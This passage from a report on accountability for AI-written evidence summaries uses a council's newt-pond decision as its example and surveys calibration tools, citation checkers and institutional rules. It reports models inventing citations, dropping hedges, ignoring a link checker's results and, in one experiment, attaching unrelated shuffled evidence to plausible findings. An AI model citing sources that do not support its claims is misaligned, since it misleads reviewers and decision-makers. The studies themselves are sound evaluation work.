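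A summarising tool can put a reviewer in a similar position. The vendor's tool linked the newt sentence to the right study and showed users an instruction to check it, so the tool worked as the vendor had promised. If the tool is judged by that promise, the only failure left is that the reviewer didn't check the sentence.

The comparison has limits. The pilots had to respond to an emergency, and the operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments. The council's reviewer, however, might have had a week and a copy of the study, and would then deserve some of the blame. Elish's concept applies to people who are blamed for things they could not properly control, so it doesn't excuse everyone who signs off carelessly.

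Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, is a counterexample. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported pain.

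Different errors in evidence summaries may lead to different kinds of unfairness. Critics can find an invented citation within days of publication, when the person named on the report is easy to blame. A missing caveat about newts might do its damage over ten years, with no dramatic event to report. Bovens notes that officials often leave before it becomes obvious that a policy has failed. By the time anyone noticed that the newts had disappeared from a pond, the analyst and reviewer might have moved on, and nobody might be held responsible.

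Elish supports the argument with a few detailed case studies and an analysis of American press coverage. This evidence shows that blame can fall on the wrong person, but not how often it does, or whether officials who act on a bad AI summary tend to blame the software, the vendor or a colleague.

### Whether there is a gap at all

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts philosophers into those who doubt that technology creates responsibility gaps, those who accept the gaps but aren't very worried, and those who think the gaps are a serious problem. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* takes the first position. It argues that there is no technology-based gap, and so rejects both the pessimists who want to halt the technology and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that autonomous AI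 does not cause a responsibility gap.

Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility. The practical difficulty is then how to deal with so many responsible people. This describes the newt pond well. Several people there had something to answer for, and the council would have to decide how much each should answer for, and to whom.

Other writers accept that responsibility gaps exist but think society can live with them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this argument by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. People accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if its makers reduce the overall risk and the risk to each person, and keep failures as rare as technically feasible.

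Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we already know what counts as reasonable care with AI, which is the hardest question. Engineers have established standards for bridges, but nobody has yet settled whether similar standards can work for AI. This reply is strong for self-driving cars but weaker for evidence summaries, because people have long known how to check a claim against its source. It would be reasonable to expect a consultant to do this for any claim that a decision depends on. It is less clear how much searching for missing studies would be reasonable.

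*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, and that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they let people embrace such gaps. This has little bearing on the council, because the AI tool left the decision with the head of planning, who still had to choose between the builder and the newts.

### What a signature can settle

The most practical way to address worries about a responsibility gap is to make someone sign the briefing. If the reviewer signs, and a committee can question the reviewer and impose consequences, the arrangement meets every part of Bovens's definition of accountability, even though the reviewer didn't write the sentence or choose the tool.

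A signature may also prevent errors. Bovens observes that people who expect a forum to judge them often change their behaviour in advance. A reviewer who expects difficult questions about newts has good reason to ask for the study before signing. A senior reviewer could probably insist on seeing it, but a junior analyst told to sign by five o'clock might not have that power.

The most obvious limit is time. Suppose the briefing contains 40 claims and each takes 15 minutes to check against its source. A full check would take ten hours, so a reviewer with one hour could check only four. The reviewer would do best to start with the claims that matter most to the decision, surely including the one about replacement ponds. Checking claims against their sources can't reveal studies the briefing leaves out, so by signing, the reviewer can only accept the risk that some are missing.

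It is therefore always fair to make the reviewer answerable, but not always fair to blame them. Blame is reasonable if the reviewer had the study, enough time to read it, enough knowledge to see why nearby ponds matter and the authority to hold the briefing back. If the head of planning allowed only an hour, he or she should take much of the blame. The reviewer can still help the committee work out whom to question next by explaining that they had an hour for 40 claims.

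The British Bat Survey, which Ammar and colleagues use as a case study, gives its reviewers more help. Volunteers put out sound recorders, and software identifies bat species from the recordings. Ecologists review uncertain identifications, especially of species that are rare or hard to tell apart. The Bat Conservation Trust verifies and publishes the results, so anyone who doubts a population trend knows which organisation to ask.

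The software could still misidentify a bat with high confidence, and the ecologists might miss the error, but they know where to start looking. The council's reviewer has 40 sentences that all sound equally certain and has to guess which ones to check.

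## Tools designed to show uncertainty and gaps

Several teams are building tools that show how strong the evidence for a claim is, or what the search failed to find. These tools could help the council's reviewer decide which of the 40 sentences to check. Most are prototypes, and published tests usually cover one component, such as the search, rather than the decisions people make with the whole tool.

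### One answer in two forms

Suppose the council asks an AI tool whether newts will use a new pond dug to replace a drained one. The tool might reply with a fluent paragraph (this answer and the studies behind it are invented):

> Newts colonise replacement ponds within about five years. Studies have found that new ponds support breeding populations, particularly where there are plants and no fish. Replacement ponds are therefore an effective way to offset the loss of a breeding site, and long-term management can help keep them valuable for newts.

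It could also present the same evidence as a structured entry:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effect | Newts bred in 14 of 22 replacement ponds within five years |
| Number and quality | Four studies, none with a comparison group; certainty low |
| Where | Lowland England (three studies) and the Netherlands (one) |
| Disagreement | Three studies found breeding in 13 of 16 ponds. The fourth, with no other newt pond within a kilometre, found it in one of six. |
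| Gaps | Nobody has followed the newts for more than six years or tested whether a new pond makes up for a drained one. |
| Search | Database version of 1 March 2026; 61 studies screened, 57 excluded (reasons listed) |

A councillor who read only the paragraph would probably approve the scheme. The entry reports that isolated ponds mostly failed, which is a strong reason to hesitate because there are no other newt ponds near the builder's site.

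At 240 words a minute, the entry takes about 24 seconds to read and the paragraph about 12, so 40 entries would add roughly eight minutes to a briefing. That is far less than the ten hours it would take to check 40 claims against their sources. The added time is probably longer than eight minutes, because people read tables of numbers more slowly than prose. A minister may have only two minutes for the whole subject.

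Some evidence suggests that people want this kind of detail. Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that users of the tool, which the British innovation charity Nesta is developing for policymakers, asked for a clearer distinction between types of evidence. But people who ask for detail may not use it. In the chatbot records that Biswas and Lin analysed, expressions of uncertainty made users only slightly more likely to ask for support. A tool could show the effect, the certainty and the most important gap first, with the rest one click away. That gap would have to be chosen well, because many readers may never click.

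### Answering only from a curated database

A model that answers only from a database of studies chosen by specialists is less likely to miss important research or cite a fake paper. Iyer and colleagues showed that this can work well for simple questions about a single conservation action, but keeping the database up to date is a harder problem.

Evidence TAP (Traceable Accountable Pipeline), a University of Cambridge project, is trying to automate that work. *AI-assisted Living Evidence Databases for Conservation Science* (2025) describes how the project's software collects papers from publishers, screens them in several stages and extracts their data into a fixed set of fields. People work with a model to turn a review's protocol into precise rules for including studies. The fully automated pipeline achieved 97% recall when compared with an earlier large review done by hand, and found relevant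 studies that the human reviewers had not included. Recall does not measure how many irrelevant papers got through or whether the extracted data were correct.

A database that keeps changing needs version numbers. The Conservation Evidence database grew by 230 actions between Iyer's exam and spring 2026, so an answer of "no evidence found" can become wrong within months. If the council records which version it used and the database keeps old versions, an auditor can later see what the council could have known.

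Conservation Evidence also has funding to build a prototype chatbot. ai@cam's *Conservation Co-pilot* identifies the main challenge as making sure the AI represents the evidence faithfully. William Sutherland, a Cambridge conservation scientist, told the University of Cambridge that users could describe a site and its species, and the chatbot would take account of details such as the soil and whether the site is in the uplands.

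Managers need such tailored advice, but a curated database offers less protection against errors in it. If nobody has studied newts on upland peat, the model has to estimate how far results from lowland clay apply, and that estimate may be wrong even if every study it cites is genuine. Imperial College London's *AI evidence pipelines could offer reliable support for conservation decisions* says that complex questions like this need further research.

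### Reporting what the search may have missed

An AI tool could publish a search record like those in systematic reviews, which would show readers where to look for omitted studies. The record would also have to cover studies dropped at the cut-off, which Elicit's explanations leave out.

When software ranks papers by likely relevance, reviewers also need a rule for when to stop reading down the list. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues argue in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that researchers need to test such rules properly. The Cambridge pipeline includes a statistical stopping rule.

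A run of irrelevant papers is only weak evidence that no relevant studies remain. Suppose 10,000 records are unread, and a reviewer checks a random 300 without finding a relevant study. If 1% of the unread records were relevant, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are relevant. But 1% of 10,000 is 100 studies, so the search could still have missed dozens. A tool could print that upper limit of 100 next to its answer.

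A language model should not write the list of gaps from scratch. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* warns that a model analysing gaps may produce a summary that reflects its training data rather than the papers it retrieved. A safer design would have ordinary software count the fields in the database and print, for example, "0 of 4 studies lasted more than six years". Even that count would cover only the studies the search had found.

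### Labels for the strength of the evidence

A label such as "certainty low" is meant to stop weak and strong findings from sounding alike. The Policy Atlas team first asked a language model to rate each document out of five stars, using written criteria. The ratings were inconsistent, and the model didn't handle different types of document well. Users also couldn't tell how it had arrived at a score, so they couldn't challenge it.

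The team replaced the stars with explicit steps. A model now reads each document's title and abstract and assigns the document to a category. Each category has a base score, which is highest for systematic reviews and meta-analyses (which combine the results of several studies statistically) and lowest for expert opinion. Fixed rules then adjust the score, for example by deducting points from a causal study with a small sample. The tool displays the model's reason for choosing the category, and uses the category only if the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold.

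This is an improvement because a user who sees "systematic review" on an opinion piece can spot the mistake, which they couldn't do with three unexplained stars. The team compared several models and prompts on 90 documents that people had labelled, and chose GPT-5.2 because it was the most accurate. The post doesn't give its accuracy. Even if it was 90%, a sample that size would leave a margin of error of about six percentage points.

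A correct category can still mislead, because it describes the type of study and not how well it was done. A careless systematic review would outrank a careful trial. To keep the scale simple, the team also gives randomised trials the same base score as quasi-experimental studies, which compare groups that were not randomly assigned. For a group of similar policies, the tool takes the highest score among the documents and then caps it if, for example, there is only one study. The post doesn't list disagreement between studies as a reason for a cap, so the four newt studies might look stronger together than they are.

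The team also recognises that the ranking reflects a particular view of evidence. Someone planning social care may learn more from interviews with the people who receive it than from a trial. The tool therefore keeps lower-ranked documents and lets users decide how much weight to give them.

*Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) describes a chatbot for doctors treating long Covid that uses existing GRADE ratings instead of asking the model to judge the strength of evidence. It draws on 74 reports of randomised trials from regularly updated systematic reviews and links each trial to the rating for the relevant treatment and outcome. This is closer to the compression stockings table than a ranking by study type is, but it works only where someone has already rated the evidence. The chatbot also combines these trials with expert guidance, other papers and trial registrations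 in a single written answer, so the wording could still obscure a rating.

### A confidence score for each claim

Strength labels describe the research. Other tools estimate how likely the model is to be right, and score each claim separately because one answer can contain both true and false statements. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split answers into claims of at most 15 words. They then combine two signals:

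*confidence* = *α* × *frequency* + (1 − *α*) × *verification*

Frequency is the share of repeated answers that contain the claim. Verification is a score from a separate check, such as asking a model how sure it is. The researchers tune *α*, a number from 0 to 1, for each model. For example, a claim that appears in eight of ten answers and has a verification score of 0.6 gets a confidence of 0.7 when *α* is 0.5. A final adjustment brings the scores closer to the model's accuracy on questions with known answers.

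The paper measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as expected calibration error. For GPT-4o on ordinary trivia, the gap was only 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. The gap was larger with the method than with the simplest baseline for Llama 3.1 (0.200, up from 0.046) and Mistral (0.123, up from 0.044), yet the paper concludes that the method improved on that baseline for every model. All the models tested are now old, and the method would need retuning for a new one.

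*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that writes full research reports with confidence scores. The agent divides a topic into sections and smaller questions. For each question, it repeatedly reasons, searches and reads, and updates a score for how well the material supports its current answer. A score appears after many of the claims in the final report. The paper treats scores above 6 as high and those below 4 as low.

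The researchers tested calibration only on short questions. The agent's calibration error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.39 for GPT-4o. Its reports scored 34.1 for quality, below all seven commercial deep research agents in the comparison, which scored between 38.2 and 48.9. The abstract states that the method significantly increases user trust, but the experiments include no user study. More trust would help only if the confidence scores in the reports were accurate, which the researchers did not test.

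A sample report on three famous investors gives reason to doubt the agent's confidence scores. The agent gave an 8 to the statement that one of them avoids companies he doesn't understand, but only a 3 to the exact share of Warren Buffett's portfolio held in Coca-Cola, which anyone could look up. The paper says the scores are higher for claims backed by figures. It cites another investor's 63.33% holding in Apple as an example of high confidence, but that claim scored 6, which is not above the paper's threshold. At one point, the agent's confidence rose from 3 to 8 after it opened a page that contained only the sentence it had already seen in the search results.

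Such a score also needs a clear explanation. An 8 beside "newts bred in 14 of 22 ponds" might mean only that a source clearly states the figure, even though the studies are weak. A reader could easily take it to mean that replacement ponds work.

### Refusing to answer

Abstention is the simplest use of a confidence score. The tool answers if the score is above a threshold and otherwise searches again, passes the question to a person or reports that it can't give a reliable answer. A higher threshold prevents more errors but also withholds more correct answers.

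To abstain effectively, a tool needs confidence scores that rank true claims above false ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A tool that gives every claim 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated if 70% of them are true, but a threshold would accept or reject them all together. Abbasli and colleagues found that a standard adjustment reduced Llama 3.1's calibration error on trivia from 0.046 to 0.013 but left the ranking unchanged, so it did not make abstention any more effective.

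Questions that contain a false assumption pose the greatest danger. The calibration error of Abbasli's method with GPT-4o rose to 0.412 on a set of questions built around misconceptions and false premises. The model gave wrong answers with high confidence, so the method gave its claims high scores. If the warden asked how wide a belt of thorny scrub should be "since it keeps dogs out of ponds", a tool like this might recommend three metres without mentioning that nobody has tested whether scrub keeps dogs out.

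In another method, one model cross-examines another to look for contradictions. On the same questions, this reduced the error to 0.112 for GPT-4o, but with Mistral the error was 0.997, almost the worst possible. For evidence summaries, checking whether the database holds any study of the action in question is more promising, because it relies on a record people can inspect rather than on the model's confidence.

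### Detecting and repairing bad citations

Rao and colleagues tested a link checker for citations to pages that don't exist. It requests each web address and classifies it as live, dead, probably invented or unknown, using the Wayback Machine to tell dead pages from invented ones. The model can then replace a bad address and check again. The share of addresses that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

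A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but often ignored its results. It kept proposing rejected addresses, in some cases for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still didn't work. For the three larger models, the status of 10% to 20% of addresses remained unknown, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked but accessible.

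A working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. Repairing a broken link could even make a false claim more convincing, because it removes a sign that something is wrong. Other tools do compare claims with sources. Rao and colleagues describe one, SemanticCite, that classifies support with 84% accuracy.

That would still produce many false alarms. Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 citations and 159 of them don't support their claims, the higher rate in Jeong's test. A checker that is right 84% of the time for both good and bad citations would catch about 134 of the bad ones and miss 25. It would also wrongly flag about 135 good ones, so about half of its warnings would be mistaken. But a reviewer would have only about 270 citations to check instead of 1,000.

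### Comparing certainty with the source

None of these citation tools is designed to detect when "may colonise" becomes "colonise". Even when models were instructed to preserve certainty, about 40% of rewrites changed it. Belem and colleagues therefore suggest having the model write several versions and adding a verifier to reject any that sound more or less certain than the source. The tool would keep one that passed. The researchers haven't tested this design.

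Their AI judge could serve as the verifier for single sentences. An early version sometimes reported a change where there was none, but that would do little harm here, since the model could just rewrite the sentence. Whole documents are harder because the tool must first match each claim with the right passage, and a sentence that combines four newt studies has no single source sentence to match. The researchers tested their version for medical reports on 160 pairs in which they controlled the change in certainty. Its verdicts generally went in the right direction, but they don't regard this as full validation.

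A list of specific questions may work better than asking a model for one overall verdict. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had models score texts on questions such as whether a summary leaves out hedges or presents a preliminary finding as fact. A small program, trained on human verdicts about English texts, then combined the scores. The researchers tested this in other languages and averaged the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for their largest model, Qwen3-235B:

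| Method | Answers based on retrieved text | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Separate questions, combined by the language model | 77.2% | 74.3% |
| Separate questions, combined by the trained program | 81.5% | 74.9% |

This gives some support to the Policy Atlas team's decision to break up its single star rating. But for answers based on retrieved text, the questions alone barely helped, and most of the gain came from training on human verdicts. The test also measured overall faithfulness, so it doesn't show how well the questions about certainty work by themselves.

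### Plausible reports from shuffled evidence

All these tools give the reader more information, but in an experiment published in July 2026, more information made some reports worse. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For each passage, the instructions stayed the same while the package of supporting evidence varied across ten conditions, giving 600 reports.

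Some packages contained extracts from the passage and short notes on them. Others contained "internal evidence", meaning readings from inside a second model as it processed the passage, such as labels for the concepts that seemed to be active. In the shuffled condition, the internal evidence came from a different case. Nobody told the auditing model this, but its instructions were to cite an item only if it directly supported a finding.

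Five reviewers contributed to a human check of 240 reports, which scored them from 1 to 5. High scores are good except in the last column:

| Evidence supplied | Correct | Tied to the passage | Useful | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled internal evidence | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

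With shuffled evidence, 39 of the 60 reports still scored at least 4 for correctness, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Readers could not have detected the problem from the number of citations either. Reports averaged 9.65 citations with shuffled evidence and 10.13 with the right internal evidence, but only 3.87 with extracts from the passage.

The model probably worked out its findings from the passage, which it could always see, and then attached whatever evidence had a suitable label. An AI synthesis could go wrong in a similar way. A model might have learned in training that newts colonise new ponds, write that claim and then cite the closest-matching studies from its search. The claim might be true, but it would not be based on the cited studies.

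Supplying both kinds of evidence produced the most useful reports but also increased misuse in all 60 cases. Across the reviewed reports, larger evidence packages were associated with more misuse (a correlation of 0.455) but not with greater usefulness (−0.029). Yoo cautions that the design can't separate the effect of a package's size from that of its contents.

The experiment used one small model, and a stronger one might have detected the mismatch. Readings from inside a model are much harder to interpret than ecological studies. The experiment also didn't test whether the reports would fool human auditors.

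Developers could test a conservation tool the same way, by replacing its studies of newt ponds with studies of nest boxes, keeping the format the same and asking the council's question again. A reliable tool would report that none of the studies answers the question. If the tool still replied that newts colonise replacement ponds within five years, and cited the nest-box studies, readers could not rely on its citations to show where its claims came from.

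## Review practices and institutional rules

Software can flag a doubtful claim, but a person still has to open the study and decide whether the claim stays in the briefing. Several organisations have written rules on who should do this and what they should disclose. The rules largely agree on the need for human checking, openness and a responsible person. Few specify how much checking is enough, and most don't name anyone to enforce them.

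### Rules for systematic reviewers

In 2025, Cochrane and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint position statement on AI with the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy, and JBI, which covers health care. Under the statement, review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They must oversee the AI and report any use in which it makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study qualifies for inclusion.

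The statement supports a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), which also cover tool developers and other groups. Developers should publish clear information about their tools, because without it reviewers have little basis for deciding whether a tool is good enough.

These rules put the burden of proof on the author. An author who wanted to replace a database search with Elicit would have to justify its low recall, while one who used Rayyan only to sort records could cite its strong test result. The four organisations publish reviews, so their editors can ask for this evidence and reject reviews that lack it, but they have no such power over an official who pastes a chatbot's summary into a briefing.

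### The CRAFT principles for policymakers

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, wrote rules for that official. The three work at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, and their paper appeared in July, three months after the South African government withdrew its draft AI policy. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The last column applies the principles to the council that had to decide about the newt pond:

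| Principle | What policymakers should do | At the council |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for and stay able to work without it | Let AI search and draft, but not rate certainty |
| Rigour | Check its output against original sources, with specialists if needed | Open the study on replacement ponds |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision it contributed to | Name the head of planning |
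| Fairness | Find out whom or what it under-represents, and look elsewhere for that | Ask for local surveys and studies in other languages |
| Transparency | Disclose where and how they used it | State that AI summarised the studies |

Fourie and colleagues want policymakers to disclose more as the model's role moves from improving language and grammar to contributing substance. This rule is sensible for most documents but risky for evidence summaries, because even a paraphrase can change how certain a finding sounds. A department that treated paraphrasing as a language edit would disclose least about a step that often alters the evidence.

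The paper follows its own rule. The three researchers disclose that they used a language model to criticise parts of the text, draft the summary table, and help with collecting and synthesising sources and with the final edit. They also state that they verified every factual claim. This is more detail than most readers get, but they don't explain how they verified the claims.

The paper doesn't test whether the five principles reduce errors, and it names no body to monitor compliance. A department could adopt them all without reading the studies.

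### A roadmap for applied ecology

In their roadmap, Ammar and colleagues recommend that users and developers agree on acceptable error rates before a tool goes into use, based on which errors would do the most harm. For the council, overlooking a study in which replacement ponds failed would be much worse than reading an irrelevant one, so it should prefer a search that returns too many studies. They also recommend testing models on data collected after training, reporting results separately for different species and regions, and warning users who apply a tool outside the conditions it was tested in.

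The roadmap proposes that journals, funders and the bodies that commission research enforce standards for testing and documentation. All three have some leverage, since a funder can withhold money and a journal can refuse a paper. But the roadmap gives no evidence that any of them have started enforcing such standards.

The British Bat Survey combines several of the recommendations. Its organisers set the detection software to be sensitive, so that it misses few bats, and rely on experts to remove false detections. The experts' corrections help improve the software. Annual reports describe the methods and any changes to them.

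A team searching for studies could copy this by accepting many doubtful papers and having an ecologist reject the bad ones. The comparison is less useful for the written summary, because the survey's experts check a species name against a recording, while a reviewer of a summary has to judge whether a sentence fairly describes several studies. The survey also uses only its own controlled data, so its experts never have to deal with fake papers or changing web pages.

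### The IPCC's unfinished debate

The IPCC has good reason to write rules on AI, since its last full assessment involved more than 700 authors and runs to about 8,000 pages. One aim of a February meeting in Reading was to recommend how assessments might include AI, according to the IPCC's *Workshops on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and on Methods of Assessment* (2026). The 41 people at the workshop on methods included AI experts from outside climate science. Most of their results were preliminary, but they firmly concluded that the IPCC needs a standing group to monitor AI and develop guidance on its use and misuse (IPCC, 2026).

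IPCC member governments discussed AI in Bangkok in March. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), Kenya, Belgium, India and Brazil called for guidelines. Russia wanted to stop authors from using AI as an authoritative source of information, while Iraq favoured AI because it could save a lot of time. These positions are compatible, since a guideline could let authors use AI to search but forbid them to cite it.

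Procedure seems to have been the main obstacle. AI was one of twelve topics in a wider review of the IPCC's rules, and governments could not agree on whether or when to set up a task group for it. They deferred the whole review to future sessions, "as appropriate". The panel's legal officer had suggested that changes in practice or guidance could deal with each topic, so guidelines on AI might not need a formal amendment. But Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues write in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that any comprehensive AI policy would still need the consensus of member governments.

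Governments have struggled to agree even on basic matters. The October session in Addis Ababa ended without agreement on when to publish the next reports. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that the resumed session would deal only with the work plan and the budget. Governments then agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). The authors held their first joint meeting in December 2025, so late rules might arrive after they have chosen much of their evidence.

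*Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Buck's team, predicts that the IPCC will settle somewhere between banning AI and requiring it. All four authors have roles in the next assessment. They warn that strict limits on AI could be unfair to non-native English speakers, citing a survey in which these speakers needed 91% more time to read papers and 51% more to write them. Translation tools could reduce that disadvantage.

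Loose rules create a different problem. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is why negotiators rarely dispute them afterwards. A model could produce a similar summary in minutes, but no government would have agreed to it. Buck and colleagues see the same problem with an official IPCC chatbot, because two officials who asked it about melting permafrost might get slightly different answers. If the IPCC doesn't build one, officials will ask companies' chatbots, which the IPCC doesn't control.

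### Government rules on disclosure and consultants

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Human review can therefore replace disclosure under the Act, while CRAFT calls for both. The Act also doesn't cover a private briefing to a minister, because nobody publishes it.

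Governments can set stricter terms for consultants through contracts. UK procurement guidance from 2024 suggested questions departments could ask bidders, including whether they had used AI to write their tender and would use it in the service. The questions were optional, and a truthful answer wouldn't show whether anyone had checked the work.

Contracts also let governments penalise errors. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay Australia's employment department the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 for a report that contained invented references. The refund depended on an outside academic reading the footnotes and finding the errors. Deloitte disclosed its use of a language model only in the corrected version.

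### A trial on nineteen evidence products

Some contractors work under much tighter rules. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a programme that answers research questions for the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten researchers used AI on 19 real products. Fifteen were rapid evidence reviews, each based on six days of desk research. The others were an annotated bibliography, a one-day evidence summary and two reports, each based on 20 days of research.

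The researchers used a general chatbot, an AI research assistant and a program for managing systematic reviews. They were not allowed to use AI to write any text for the reviews or to upload documents to the tools.

The trial did not measure hours saved or count errors. Instead, the researchers commented on the tools after each product, and the team classified the comments:

| Subject of the comments | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
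|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 44% | 50% | 6% |
| Credibility of the results | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| Ease of tracing sources | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| Relevance to the question | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Overall quality | 22% | 50% | 28% |

The favourable comments on speed are weak evidence that the products took less time. Avis and colleagues also report concerns about how long it took to work with the tools, and the programme gave researchers extra time to reflect on them. Even when a tool answers in seconds, checking the answer can take up all the time saved.

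The team judged the tools "ideal" for four of the nineteen products, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for eleven and of "no use" for three. The tools helped most when researchers were first getting to know a subject, and did poorly on complex questions. The research assistant tool favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North. The review program didn't fit the existing process for producing mpox summaries, and the team thought it might have worked better in one designed around it.

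The ban on uploading documents had a legal basis. Many tools' terms require users to own the copyright in whatever they upload, and some make the user pay the provider's legal costs if a copyright owner sues. A researcher who obeys such terms can't upload most published papers, which may lead people to work from abstracts instead.

Because the researchers wrote the text themselves, the trial can't show how well people review AI-written summaries. The tools are also about two years old, and this field changes quickly. Avis and colleagues describe two tests by Haman and Školník. In 2023, the pair found that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed did not exist and advised researchers not to use it. Two years later, they tested ChatGPT with a deep research tool and strongly recommended it. An institution that bans or approves a product by name will therefore need to revisit its decision often.

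### Owners and records

Naming an owner for a summary is the easiest practice to adopt. The owner should know about the role before the work starts, so they have time to check the sources. The argument for naming an owner relies more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence from trials.

A useful record would list the model and its version, the date, the prompts, the documents retrieved and the person who checked each important claim. It would have shown what part, if any, a model played in the incidents in the United States, South Africa and Queensland. A record helps only if somebody reads it, and it won't let an auditor reproduce the summary exactly, because the same prompt can produce a different answer.

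### How well people find errors

Experts miss many errors even when they read carefully. Schroter and colleagues describe an experiment in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008) in which reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* received papers with nine major errors added. On average, the reviewers found about three. Park and colleagues likewise found that most people failed to report a missing step in an AI explanation.

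Reviewers may do better with the source open and a narrow question. Peters and Chin-Yee's coders looked for specific features, such as the present tense. They agreed with each other far more than the participants in Belem and colleagues' study, who were asked which sentence sounded more certain. The comparison is rough because the coders had more practice, but it supports giving reviewers a checklist rather than asking them to "check for accuracy".

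For the sentence "newts colonise replacement ponds within five years", a reviewer could ask:

- Does the study report this result, or only mention it?
- Did it cover similar ponds, in a similar place?
- Has the summary dropped a hedge, a number or a condition?
- Does the study recommend the action, or did the summary add that?

The third question would have caught both missing parts of the sentence, "may" and "if other newt ponds lie nearby".

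### A second reader

A second reader helps most when working independently of the first. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020), Gartlehner and colleagues found that two people screening the same abstracts missed about 3%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the pair would have missed 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.7%. The actual figure was higher, probably because some abstracts mislead both readers.

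The council's reviewer compared the briefing with the consultant's report, which contained the same faulty sentence, and so did not act as an independent second reader. Such a reader would read the study first and write down its main result before seeing the summary.

A model can serve as an additional reader, since it may catch details that a person overlooked, as happened in the fisheries test by Spillias and colleagues. But it shouldn't replace the second human reader, especially when checking for omissions, where the models in Park's experiment were weakest.

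### Looking for what is missing

Checking a summary's claims can't reveal which studies it left out. To find those, a specialist has to list the studies, places and unwelcome results that a good answer should mention, then compare that list with the references. For the newt pond, an ecologist might expect evidence on isolated ponds and notice that the briefing has none.

Specialists can overlook studies too, so a separate search is a useful addition. In Lau and Golder's comparison, Elicit and the human searches each found studies that the other missed.

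Buck and colleagues discuss a more demanding version for the IPCC, in which each chapter team would produce an official AI-written "shadow" chapter and justify every point where its own judgement differs. This would expose omissions in both texts, but Buck and colleagues warn that chapter authors might find the work tiring and demoralising. A small council could do something similar for one important question without much trouble.

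### Forming a view first

Readers who have seen a fluent answer may find it hard to imagine another. One remedy is for them to write down the answer they expect, and how sure they are of it, before opening the AI text. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar measures on decisions about nutrition in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The measures reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than showing them an explanation did. But people rated the most effective designs lowest, so staff may drop the practice unless a manager insists on it.

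The method also has a drawback when the AI is right, because people with firm views are harder to correct. An experienced ecologist's first view is probably worth writing down. An adviser who is new to the subject might do better to list questions, such as "Has anyone tested this on isolated ponds?", and see which ones they can answer from the summary.

### A spot check of 60 claims

Many reviewers have time to check only a sample. Suppose a briefing contains 60 claims, three of them wrong, and a reviewer checks ten at random. The chance of missing all three errors is:

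(50 × 49 × 48) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.57

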